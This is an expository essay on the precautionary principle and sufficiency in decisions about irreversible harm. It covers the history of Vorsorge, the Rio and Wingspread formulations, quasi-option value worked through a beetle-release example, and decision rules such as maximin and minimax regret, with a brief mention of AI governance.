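# The precautionary principle and sufficiency limits in decisions about irreversible technological harm

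## Two ideas about when to hold back

The precautionary principle is a family of principles about uncertain harms. On all versions, uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse inaction, and on some it also requires action. Sufficiency is the view that what matters is having enough. Its ecological version adds that resource use should stay below a limit. The precautionary principle developed in environmental law, and sufficiency mostly in moral philosophy. Both bear on whether to go ahead with something useful that may do irreversible damage.

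Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) worked very well in refrigerators and spray cans, but in 1974 there was a warning that these gases might destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection of case histories, treats that warning as the signal for action, but notes that some people may see important clues earlier. *More or less precaution?*, a chapter in the sequel, reports that Johnson & Johnson removed CFCs from its aerosols in 1977, eight years before anyone discovered the ozone hole. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that bans production of the gases, followed in 1987. Ekman's *Precautionary principle*, a reference entry for the environmental humanities, counts this episode among those that made the principle important.

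A minister deciding whether to restrict CFCs in 1974 knew of no ozone hole and had no treaty to follow. Precaution concerns how strong the evidence must be before the state takes a popular product off the shelves, given that the product may turn out to be harmless. Sufficiency concerns how much of the product people need, which remains an open question however clear the chemistry becomes. For example, keeping food cold meets a more basic need than hairspray does.

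Governments already weigh costs and benefits every day. They would want a special principle for such cases largely because of who is affected by each choice. The European Environment Agency points out that prevention usually has tangible costs that fall soon and on someone in particular, while the harm from doing nothing tends to come late and to nobody in particular. A factory owner who has to retool will complain this year, but the people who will get skin cancer in thirty years can't object because they don't know who they are.

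### Where precaution came from

In this context, "precaution" translates the German *Vorsorge*, which roughly means foresight or making provision. The West German federal government published its first environment programme in October 1971 (Bundesregierung, 1971). In the introduction, the interior minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, wrote that environmental protection must not only react to damage already done but also prevent damage through *Vorsorge* and planning. The programme also states that, for the sake of future generations, society must never fully use nature's capacity to absorb burdens, which fits sufficiency at least as well as precaution.

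The Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, a law on air pollution and noise, made precaution a binding aim in addition to protection against harmful effects. The Bundesregierung (1978) explained this aim in its first report on the law, listing the *Vorsorgeprinzip* (precautionary principle) alongside the principles that the polluter pays and that the state works with citizens and business. The report defined precaution as environmental policy that goes beyond warding off imminent dangers and repairing damage, and also protects the natural foundations of life and draws on them sparingly. Scientific uncertainty does not appear in that definition, and half of it is about using less.

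Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, has kept both parts of the principle. Its statement *Precautionary principle* (2021) distinguishes risk prevention, which means acting early on incomplete knowledge, from taking care of resources, which means managing water, soil and air so that they last. Outside Germany, the part about uncertainty became better known.

The precautionary principle spread beyond West Germany partly because of trade. In the 1980s, as Jordan and O'Riordan recount in their history of the principle, the West German government used *Vorsorge* to justify vigorous policies on acid rain, global warming and the pollution of the North Sea. It then pressed its European partners to adopt similar standards, in part so that German industry would not be at a competitive disadvantage. Nobody had agreed on what the word meant (one German commentator found at least eleven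 meanings), and the negotiators of the Maastricht Treaty on European Union included the principle without defining it.

Governments adopted the precautionary principle worldwide in the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). In Principle 15, states undertake to apply a "precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities". Its second sentence is the one people quote: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..." Irreversible damage here means a loss that nobody can undo, or that can be undone only at a prohibitive cost or over a very long time.

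The other standard text came from a much smaller meeting. In January 1998 the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers, treaty negotiators and activists at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), binds no government. Under it, people should take precautionary measures when any activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". In such cases the burden of proof falls on the activity's proponent rather than the public.

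### The two formulations compared

| | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A threat of serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat of harm to human health or the environment, with no minimum size |
| Evidence | Less than full scientific certainty; no minimum | Some causal links still open; no minimum |
| Consequence | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone measures | People should take measures |
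| Cost | Measures must be cost-effective | No mention |
| Burden of proof | No mention | On the proponent of the activity |
| Who must act | States, according to their capabilities | Governments, companies, communities, scientists and other individuals |
| Procedure | None here, though Principle 10 covers public participation | Open and democratic, with affected parties present and every alternative on the table, including no action |

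The two are more alike on evidence than their reputations suggest. Both rule out waiting for full proof, and neither sets a minimum level of evidence, so a reader of either cannot tell whether one worrying laboratory result is enough. They differ in what they require once there is a threat. Under Principle 15, the minister of 1974 could not have justified waiting by arguing that the chemistry was unfinished, but he could still have refused to act on the grounds that substitutes for CFCs cost too much. The Wingspread wording would have required him to take some measure, and the manufacturers would have had to make the case that CFCs were safe.

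Philosophers call these the weak and the strong version. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, describes the weak version as a permission, meaning that acting on thin evidence may be acceptable when much is at stake. On the strong version, society has reason to prevent a potentially very harmful activity unless someone has shown that its risks are not too serious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* accordingly treats Rio as the weaker of the two texts. The label fits the second sentence of Principle 15 better than the first, in which states accept a duty to apply precaution, though how much is left unspecified.

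"Weak" and "strong" are ends of a scale, and in 1990 governments took positions at both ends. Jordan and O'Riordan contrast a British policy paper with a declaration by the states around the North Sea. The British government promised precautionary action on inconclusive science "if the balance of likely costs and benefits justifies it". The North Sea states promised to avoid potentially damaging impacts of toxic substances even with "no scientific evidence to prove a causal link between emissions and effects". The European Union's online glossary, which Ekman quotes, is stricter than Wingspread in one respect. Under its definition, an action should not go ahead if it might cause harm and scientists have not reached agreement, though officials may review the matter as more information comes in.

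The legal scholars Cameron and Abouchar, whom Jordan and O'Riordan cite, complained that a measure which must first pass a rigorous comparison of costs and benefits is preventive rather than precautionary. That seems a little harsh, since such a comparison can leave room for harms whose probability nobody knows. But their complaint does identify a problem with the weak version, which removes only one bad excuse for inaction. The strong version has the opposite problem. Nobody can show that a new substance is harmless in every circumstance, so everything depends on how much proof is enough. Munthe also stresses that any measure against a risk brings further costs and risks.

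### Harm, knowledge, measure

For all the variety, every version has the same three parts: a harm, a state of knowledge about that harm, and a measure. Munthe takes over an image from the philosopher Daniel Steel, who speaks of a tripod made up of a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. One can write any version as a sentence with three blanks:

*If an activity may cause harm of kind H, and the evidence for this reaches level K, then take measure M.*

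The Rio Declaration calls for cost-effective measures without delay when there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, even if the evidence falls short of full certainty. The Wingspread Statement covers a wider range of harms and does not require the measures to be cost-effective. Much of the disagreement over "the" precautionary principle arises because people differ on which harms it covers, how much evidence it requires, and what measures it calls for.

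The blanks also depend on one another. With a very low K and a drastic M, a faint suspicion would be enough to ban almost anything, including whatever replaced the banned product. Hardly anyone would object to the same low K with a mild M, such as a monitoring programme. In the Umweltbundesamt's account, the possible responses range from collecting information to an outright ban, and the legislature has to choose among them, though critics often write as if precaution meant prohibition. People also disagree about what the sentence is for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes principles for choosing an action, for deciding what to believe, and for running the decision process.

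### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The knowledge condition needs more precise terms than everyday English provides. *Risk*, in the technical sense, means that people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. *Uncertainty* means they know the possible outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them. *Ignorance* means they do not know all the possible outcomes.

The European Environment Agency gives examples of risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Asbestos has been an example of risk since 1965, because scientists know which lung diseases and cancers it causes, and how often. Antibiotics in animal feed were an example of uncertainty from 1969. Scientists could see that the practice might lead to resistance to the same drugs in humans, but not how likely this was. CFCs before 1974 are an example of ignorance, because nobody had considered, even as a remote possibility,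 that spray cans might damage the ozone layer.

These labels apply to a particular effect at a particular date, so one substance can have several. The agency dates the first clear warning about asbestos to 1898, but it places mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, under ignorance until 1959. The "lack of full scientific certainty" in the United Nations declaration is looser than any of the three labels. It covers doubts about causes as well as missing probabilities, and read strictly, it could also cover a well-measured risk.

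Principle 15 is difficult to apply under ignorance, when nobody has identified a threat to trigger it or thought of a measure that could be postponed. The European Environment Agency's advice is therefore indirect: treating general properties, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment, as warning signs, monitoring for a long time, and avoiding dependence on a single technology. In *More or less precaution?*, the agency adds that the principle is most relevant where people know little compared with what they do not know, as with emerging technologies. This is sensible but uncomfortable, because precaution then matters most where people have the least guidance on what to be careful about.

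### Enough for each, and a limit for all

Applied to the CFC decision, sufficiency concerns how much people use. It can mean that everyone should have enough or, in its ecological sense, that people together should not use more than some limit. A *floor* is the least that everyone should have, and a *ceiling* is the most that anyone, or everyone together, should use or build.

Gough (2023), in *Sufficiency as a value standard*, joins the two. His floor consists of universal human needs, which people in different places meet with different goods. His ceiling comes from planetary boundaries, the estimated limits within which the Earth's natural systems remain safe. He calls goods above the ceiling ungeneralisable luxuries, which some people can enjoy only because others do not. He concludes that cleaner supply alone cannot secure a safe climate, and that governments must also reduce demand,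 which they can do fairly only if they distinguish necessities from luxuries. One can accept the floor and reject the ceiling. Philosophers of sufficiency disagree about where the floor lies and whether anything above it matters.

Precaution is about what to do when the danger is uncertain, and sufficiency is about how much is worth having. If chemists in 1974 had known exactly how many tonnes of CFCs the ozone layer could withstand, there would have been little need for precaution, but somebody would still have had to decide who got those tonnes and whether refrigerators came before hairspray. If instead everyone had agreed that refrigeration was a basic need but nobody had known what CFCs did in the upper atmosphere, sufficiency would have been a reason to want refrigerators but no help in judging the evidence against CFCs.

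The two ideas often support the same decision, because a limit on total use also limits the damage if the worst suspicion turns out to be right. The West German rule of 1971, never to use nature's capacity to its limit, combines both. But they can also conflict, as when a ban on a gas that keeps food from spoiling may push somebody below the sufficiency floor. Both sides of that argument can cite the United Nations declaration. Under Principle 8, states should reduce and eliminate unsustainable production and consumption, and under Principle 5, they must cooperate to eradicate poverty.

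Thirteen years passed between the warning about CFCs and the treaty, which was quick compared with the European case histories, where the gap between warning and action was often decades. Ethicists have since applied the precautionary principle to other technologies, and Munthe lists artificial intelligence among them. But an AI company may decide within months whether to train a larger system or release a finished one, and it may have to do so before anyone knows quite what the system can do. How far can two ideas developed for slow harms, one about acting on doubtful evidence and one about having enough, guide these decisions?

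## What makes a harm irreversible, and what waiting is worth

Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration applies to "serious or irreversible damage", so read literally it would cover a trivial loss as long as the loss was permanent. France's Loi Barnier of 1995, quoted in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000), covers only damage that is both large and irreversible. The French wording seems better, because people often lose things permanently without minding much. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth.

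### Senses of "irreversible"

Some losses are physically final. Nobody can bring back an extinct species or a person killed by air pollution. Many other losses are reversible in principle, but only at a cost that nobody will pay. Sunstein notes that people can restore even a lost forest, and he suggests treating irreversibility as a scale of costs rather than a line between the reversible and the irreversible.

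Nature may also repair the damage, but too slowly for the people who suffer from it. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, describe lakes that sewage has filled with algae. When the sewage stops, the lake does not recover by reversing the steps of its decline, because the algae sink and their nutrients circulate again. Trout may take many years to recover, or never recover if another fish has replaced them. Fisher and Hanemann treat permanent damage as an extreme case of slow recovery, in which the delay is infinite or at least longer than anyone's planning horizon.

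Money can compensate people for a loss without replacing what they lost. A government that diverts a wild river could pay everyone who used to fish there, and even dig an artificial channel of the same length, but the channel would not be the same river.

Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic uses of the word. For each, he examines what the word applies to and whether it evaluates as well as describes. In environmental debates it usually does both. The word tends to imply that a change is bad, so people rarely call a cure irreversible, even when it is permanent.

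The remedies also depend on what makes the harm hard to reverse. If the obstacle is cost, a company can pay a deposit that covers the clean-up, or engineers may find a cheaper method. A deposit can't bring back an extinct species. If recovery takes two hundred years, most of the people with a claim to compensation haven't been born yet, and if the lost thing was unique, they may reasonably not accept money as a substitute.

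### The objection that every act is irreversible

In a sense every choice is irreversible, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Sunstein adds that delaying an oil project in Alaska for five years is also irreversible, since people lose the oil they would have had in those years. If losses like these count as irreversible harm, a principle against such harm forbids both the drilling and the delay.

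Sunstein argues that whether an act is irreversible depends on how one describes it. A highway described as the use of certain land in May is irreversible by definition, even if the government can remove the highway in June. People who worry about irreversible environmental damage mean a large change for the worse that is permanent or nearly so. This definition excludes trivial cases such as a game of tennis, but mainly because it requires the harm to be large. Permanence only makes a bad thing worse, as length makes a prison sentence worse, and it is unclear why it should need its own principle.

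Sunstein finds two reasons why irreversibility might matter. The first, from environmental ethics, is that tigers, for example, are different in kind from anything people could have instead, including money. People still trade unlike goods against each other every day, so this does not make tigers infinitely valuable, and Sunstein concedes that no particular policy follows from it. The second, from economics, is that an irreversible choice removes later choices, which is a loss if people expect to know more later.

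### The value of keeping a choice open

Two papers independently established the economic argument. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to keep a virgin redwood forest for recreation or let loggers clear it. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both cases, the authorities do not yet know how much people will value the forest in future, but they will know more later. If they keep the forest now, they can still cut it down later, but cutting it down is permanent.

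Suppose a regulator must decide whether to release a beetle that eats an invasive weed. Once the beetle breeds in the wild, nobody can recall it. If it is released, farmers gain €10 million in the first year. After that, the beetle either keeps to the weed, which is worth another €60 million, or moves on to crops, which costs €50 million. On present knowledge, the two outcomes are equally likely.

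| | Beetle keeps to the weed | Beetle moves on to crops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 70 | −40 | 15 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 60 | −50 | 5 |
| Wait a year, learn which it is, release only if safe | 60 | 0 | 30 |

Waiting means giving up the 10 that farmers would have gained in the first year. If the regulator learns nothing in that time, waiting is worth 15 − 10, or 5. If she learns which kind of beetle it is, she avoids the bad outcome, and waiting is worth 30 on average. If *p* is the chance that a year's research shows which kind it is, waiting is worth 5 × (1 − *p*) + 30 × *p*, or 5 + 25*p*. This exceeds 15, the value of not waiting, only if *p* is greater than 0.4.

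A regulator who works only with today's averages would compare 15 with 5 and release the beetle. That comparison omits the *quasi-option value*, the extra value of an action that keeps choices open while more is learned. Many writers, including Sunstein, call it option value. Fisher and Hanemann calculate it as the difference between two values of information. If the regulator waits, certain knowledge is worth 25 to her, because it raises her average from 5 to 30. If she releases the beetle, the same knowledge is worth nothing, because she can't act on it. The quasi-option value is therefore 25 if she is certain to learn, and 25*p* if her chance of learning is *p*. Waiting can still be a mistake when this value is positive. For example, if the chance of learning is one in five, the value is 5, which is less than the 10 that farmers lose.

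Even an official who is willing to change course can make this error. Fisher and Hanemann compare an official who fixes the whole plan in advance with one who revises it whenever new information arrives but never expects any. Both make the same first choice, and if that choice is irreversible, the second official has nothing left to revise.

The regulator in the example cares only about the average outcome, so the result does not depend on risk aversion. Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, would reject the release without using any probabilities.

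The example also shows that reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the regulator is certain to learn the truth within the year and can pay to exterminate the beetle if it attacks crops. If extermination were free, releasing now would be worth 40 and waiting only 30. Each euro that extermination costs lowers the value of releasing now by half a euro, because there is a 50% chance she will have to pay it. Waiting is therefore better once extermination costs more than 20, even though the beetle can still be removed.

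The calculation uses probabilities, but the precautionary principle is mainly meant for cases where nobody has reliable ones. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. If the regulator is certain to learn the truth within a year, waiting is better whenever the chance of a good outcome is below 0.8, so experts who disagree about whether that chance is 0.3 or 0.7 can agree to wait. But someone still has to estimate how likely the research is to succeed, which can be as hard as estimating the danger.

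### When the argument fails

In the beetle example, the choice is all-or-nothing, and a million euros is worth the same in good years and bad. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the 1974 papers proved their result for such cases. But other activities, such as burning coal, can be cut back a little at a time, and people who have become poorer feel each further loss more. Under those conditions, the prospect of knowing more later can be a reason to take more risk today.

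In 1980 Epstein gave a general test for how the prospect of better information should affect what we do now. It depends on how the effect of slightly more activity today on expected future welfare varies with people's beliefs about the danger. Better information will spread those beliefs out, towards alarm in some cases and reassurance in others. If the effect is a concave function of beliefs, meaning that its average over the spread of beliefs is lower than its value at the average belief, the prospect of better information is a reason to do less now. If the function is convex, it is a reason to do more. One of Epstein's examples is a firm that buys machines before it knows the price of its product and hires workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm should buy fewer machines when it expects to learn more. If they can't, it may need extra machines to profit from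 a high price.

Gollier and colleagues worked out the test for a good that may turn out to be toxic. People consume an amount *c*₁ today and *c*₂ later. A fraction *δ* of today's amount is still around in the later period, so the total is *δc*₁ + *c*₂, and each unit of it does an unknown amount of damage *x*. This is a stock harm, one that depends on an accumulated total. Society chooses *c*₁ now and *c*₂ after scientists have reported on *x*, so as to maximise

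*u*(*c*₁) + the expected value of *v*(*c*₂ − *x*(*δc*₁ + *c*₂)),

where *u* and *v* convert consumption into well-being.

A better report lets people adapt, so they can expect to be better off later, which gives them less reason to make sacrifices today. But it also makes their future consumption harder to predict today, because they will consume a lot after good news and cut back after bad news. Prudent people respond to this uncertainty by consuming less now, much as they save more when their job is insecure.

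The first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. The effect of unpredictability depends on absolute prudence, *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″, which measures how strongly people save against an uncertain future. Expecting better information later justifies more prevention now only if *P* is greater than 2*A*.

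For the form of *v* that economists use most, with constant relative risk aversion *γ*, this means that *γ* must be below 1. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of *γ* range from 0.1 to 100, and that explaining the high returns on shares would require a value of around 30. We cannot tell from these estimates whether real societies meet the condition, and a value of 30 would be far too high to support precaution.

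Gollier and colleagues also ran numerical examples, in which a report could shift even odds to as much as 70:30. With *γ* at 0.5, the most informative report reduced the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4. That level fell below 2 when they added an irreversibility condition, under which nobody can remove the substance faster than it decays. With *γ* at 2 and no such condition, better information increased consumption today. When they added the condition, consumption fell at some levels of information and rose at others. With *γ* at exactly 1, learning had no effect unless the irreversibility condition took effect. They suggest that this may be why learning hardly mattered in some well-known climate models, which assume that value.

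Even *P* > 2*A* guarantees the result only for a particular family of utility functions, for small risks, or for risks with two possible outcomes. In other cases, there are examples in either direction.

Narain and colleagues object that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Epstein's test is only sufficient. The two sides disagree partly because they want to prove different things. Gollier and colleagues look for conditions under which every improvement in information favours precaution, but a particular improvement can favour it even when those conditions don't hold. Narain and colleagues also define the most flexible choice as the one that leaves most room later, which may mean buying more machines rather than doing little. On their definition, the argument holds whenever better information moves the best choice closer to the most flexible one. They consider real exceptions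 rare. A later paper, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, reports that the argument fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. In the standard model that is the same as a high *γ*, so the two camps are closer than they seem.

### Prevention can be irreversible too

A power company that fits filters to its chimneys cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observes that most investment is also a sunk cost that can be delayed to learn more. The power company therefore has the same reason to wait before buying filters as the regulator has before releasing the beetle.

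Kolstad applied this to pollution control in 1996. In his model, as Gollier and colleagues describe it, a society that builds up control equipment and then learns that the damage is low can't get rid of the equipment right away, so early precaution turns out to be the wrong choice. A year later, Ulph and Ulph found that irreversibility can sometimes justify higher emissions today, even in a textbook model of global warming.

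Suppose a filter costs 20, and the smoke is equally likely to be harmless or so harmful that the filter is clearly worth having. Fitting it now costs 20. Waiting a year for a reliable study means paying the 20 only half the time, or 10 on average, but if the smoke is harmful, it does permanent damage during that year. Fitting the filter now is cheaper on average only if that damage would be more than 20.

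Sunstein sums up the situation as "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and he thinks the permanent losses from warming justify the sunk costs of cutting emissions. His case is stronger because the two kinds of loss rarely last equally long. Filters wear out, and a country can earn back the money it wasted on them, but it can't bring back an extinct species.

### When only use teaches anything

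Fisher and Hanemann assume that information arrives whatever the authority does, either with time or through a separate research programme. This is doubtful for many technologies. If the regulator can discover what the beetle eats only by releasing it, she learns nothing by waiting a year, so *p* is zero and she should either release it now or never release it. Releasing it would reveal its diet too late for her to reverse the decision, though perhaps in time to inform regulators in neighbouring countries.

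A trial may avoid this problem. Suppose she releases the beetle on an island that accounts for a tenth of the gains and losses, and learns within a year whether it is safe. If it is, she releases it everywhere and gains 61 in total; if not, she loses 4. The average is 28.5, far better than the 15 from releasing it everywhere now and almost as good as the 30 from learning without any release.

However, a small trial can be as irreversible as a large one if the harm spreads by itself. If the beetles escape from the island to the mainland before anyone knows what they eat, the regulator has given up most of the first year's gain and still taken the full gamble, an outcome worth only 6. With these numbers, the trial is still better than a full release as long as the chance of escape is below 0.6.

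A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial of limited duration and scale. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) recommends sandboxes for many uses of AI, as a middle course between permission and prohibition while regulators learn how serious each kind of mistake would be. He makes an exception for foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which developers build many applications, because they have so many possible uses that regulators have no credible way to work out how serious those mistakes would be.

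### Paying to keep options open

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned quasi-option value into a version of the precautionary principle. Under his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and lack information about its size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo while new information comes in. The principle requires more than Rio's second sentence, which only rules out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but less than a ban, since regulators need not buy an option that costs more than it is worth.

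Preserving an option may require only partial limits on an activity. Sunstein cites the American judge Richard Posner, who argued in 2004 for modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions as a way to buy the option of slowing warming later at a lower cost. The cuts would leave less gas in the air and might encourage companies to invent cheaper ways to cut emissions.

The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. Some appeals courts used to presume irreparable harm whenever an agency skipped the study, and normally halted the project. They made an exception if halting it would also do irreparable harm, for instance by preventing loggers from removing diseased trees that could infect a whole forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected a presumption of irreparable harm in environmental cases and told judges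 to weigh the harms on each side.

Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave another reason for halting some projects early. Officials are reluctant to tear down what they have half built, so even an excellent study may change nothing if it arrives late. A half-built road could be removed, but in practice giving it up may be as hard as bringing back an extinct species. On this view, a court that halts construction for six months does so as much to keep the study useful as to protect the land.

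Sunstein himself raises the main criticism of his principle. If a country replaces coal plants with nuclear plants to avoid irreversible warming, it takes on other irreversible risks, and the principle seems to forbid both choices. The Center for Progressive Reform, in *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing*, answers this kind of objection with the example of offshore oil. It argues that drilling and nuclear power both carry serious risks, but using less energy carries hardly any. This is a fair reply where such an alternative exists, and a good reason to look for one before comparing disasters. Where none exists, regulators still have to estimate how likely and how large each loss is, which they had hoped to avoid by using the principle.

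The economists Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve more flexibility when uncertainty is greater has a weak economic basis, because other effects, such as the wish to save more for an uncertain future, complicate it. Sunstein himself offers no formula for the size of the premium for flexibility.

Who pays the premium also matters. Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein cites, argued that it makes no sense for people today to pay for the problems of descendants who will almost certainly be richer. Sunstein accepts that this strengthens the case for waiting to act, but points out that waiting can also leave those descendants with fewer choices, however rich they are. Among people alive now, the premium may fall on those least able to afford it. Genetic engineering, for example, carries some irreversible risks, but poor countries stand to gain the most from it.

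Flexibility is not always worth having. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. A regulator who expects heavy lobbying may likewise do better with a firm rule than with a promise to review the evidence every year. A firm rule may also get the filters built sooner, since Pindyck stresses that governments need stable, credible policies if they want companies to invest. But a firm rule is also harder to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

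## Precaution as a rule for choosing

The regulator in the beetle example could calculate the quasi-option value of waiting because she had a probability for each outcome. Without probabilities, she could still use maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. She would only need to rank the outcomes, without measuring how bad each one is.

A table with two options and two scenarios, adapted from one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows the problem. Suppose a ministry must choose between two crop varieties. The numbers measure how well off the farmers will be.

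| | Good weather | Bad weather |
|---|---|---|
| Variety A | 7 | 6 |
| Variety B | 15 | 5 |

Maximin picks variety A because its worst outcome is 6, while B's is 5. It would still pick A if B were worth 15 million in good weather, or if the chance of good weather were 99%. At 99%, A is worth 6.99 on average and B 14.9. The choice makes sense if the difference between 5 and 6 is important, for instance if farmers go hungry at 5 but not at 6. Otherwise, hardly anyone would give up B's much larger value in good weather to gain 1 in bad weather.

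### Gardiner's four conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for the cases in which maximin is reasonable. In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), he adapted four conditions from John Rawls, who had used maximin in his theory of justice:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
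3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

The guaranteed minimum must also be acceptable in itself, since there is little point in guaranteeing a disastrous outcome. The crop example fails because the farmers would care a lot about the difference between 7 and 15.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. Say a family pays €500 a year to insure a house worth €300,000. Losing the house without compensation would be unacceptable to them, a house fire is a realistic threat, and saving the €500 would make little difference to them. The condition about likelihoods fits less well, because insurers use good statistics on fires to set the premium, so someone knows the odds even if the family does not. The example also shows why the condition about gains is needed. Under maximin alone, the family should be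 willing to pay even €290,000 a year, because that is still better than losing €300,000.

Climate change fits the condition about likelihoods better. Scientists can give only wide ranges for much of the warming, and they know less about its effects on economies and politics. The philosopher Catriona McKinnon's example of the unacceptable outcome is a "Methane Nightmare", in which people take no precautions and survival on Earth becomes very difficult or impossible. She considers this scientifically plausible, though nobody can give it a probability. She calls the worst outcome of taking precautions "Unnecessary Expenditure".

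The condition about gains is harder to meet, because it depends on who makes the cuts. Rich countries that cut their emissions might mostly lose comforts. Simon Caney, another philosopher, argues that strict cuts need not deprive anyone of their human rights as long as affluent people bear the burden. But a poor country that gives up cheap electricity loses something it needs, and its guaranteed minimum may be unacceptable too. Gardiner thinks that disputes about climate policy are about whether the conditions hold, for example which outcomes are unacceptable. That seems right, but it means that two people can accept his principle and still disagree about every actual policy.

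According to Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that a far-fetched fantasy is not enough to justify precaution. The philosopher David Resnik asks for scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, such as an analogy or a precedent, but he allows that a plausible threat may still be very improbable.

McKinnon also gives a moral reason for using maximin on climate policy. If justice means making the worst-off people as well off as possible, and future people count, then a society should choose the policy with the least unjust worst case. Since many people reject that view of justice, she adds an independent argument that no generation should impose on later ones conditions that it could not accept itself and that would make justice impossible.

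Other writers doubt that Gardiner's conditions capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weak to strong. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* says that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems when it brings high risks and costs, rules out large benefits or "miracles", or creates new risks of unknown probability. Gardiner's conditions exclude the second situation, because people who might get a miracle care a great deal about gains above the minimum. The conditions help less when the precaution is itself risky.

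### A dying lake

In 1997 the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The authorities can add iron acetate or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the iron will save the lake and nothing else will. Another is that the lake will recover by itself, and a third is that it will die whatever anyone does. Everyone agrees that the iron will harm land animals that drink from the lake. In the example, the dead lake has a value of −12 and the harm to animals a value of −5.

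| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 | −12 |

Maximin says to do nothing, because the worst outcome of adding iron is a dead lake and sick animals as well.

*Minimax regret* is another rule that works without probabilities. An option's regret in a scenario is the gap between its result and the best result any option would have given in that scenario. The rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

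| Regret | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |

Under minimax regret, the authorities should add the iron. The economists Chisholm and Clarke prefer this rule as a version of precaution because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. Hansson defends maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst cases. He adds that minimax regret requires numbers for how good or bad the outcomes are, while maximin requires only a ranking of them.

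Hansson's example seems to count against his own conclusion. If the iron did no more harm than upsetting one sheep's stomach, maximin would still rule out using it, because a dead lake and a sick sheep are worse than a dead lake alone. Minimax regret would recommend the iron as long as its side effects were less than half as bad as losing the lake. Gardiner's conditions exclude the case, because maximin guarantees nothing better here than a dead lake, which is presumably unacceptable.

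Minimax regret has its own fault, which is that adding an option the authorities will reject can change their choice between the others. Suppose an engineer offers to dredge the lake, which would do 6 units of damage and save the lake only in the scenario where it would die with or without iron. The best available result in that scenario is now −6, so the regret of adding iron rises from 5 to 11 and the regret of doing nothing from 0 to 6. The largest regrets are now 11 for iron, 7 for doing nothing and 13 for dredging. Under this rule, the authorities should therefore switch from adding iron to doing nothing, even though they will not choose dredging.

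### Striking out dangerous options

In 2003 the philosopher Martin Peterson proposed a rule that narrows the options and leaves the final choice to another rule. The decision-maker removes any option that has a non-zero probability of turning out worse than some fixed level *c*.

At the lake, setting *c* at −15 rules out the iron and leaves only doing nothing. Setting it at −10 rules out both, since either can end with a dead lake, leaving no options. The same could happen with almost any serious decision, because almost every option has some tiny chance of disaster. A ban on a pesticide might lead to a poor harvest, then a famine, then a war. That is very unlikely, but nobody can give it a probability of exactly zero.

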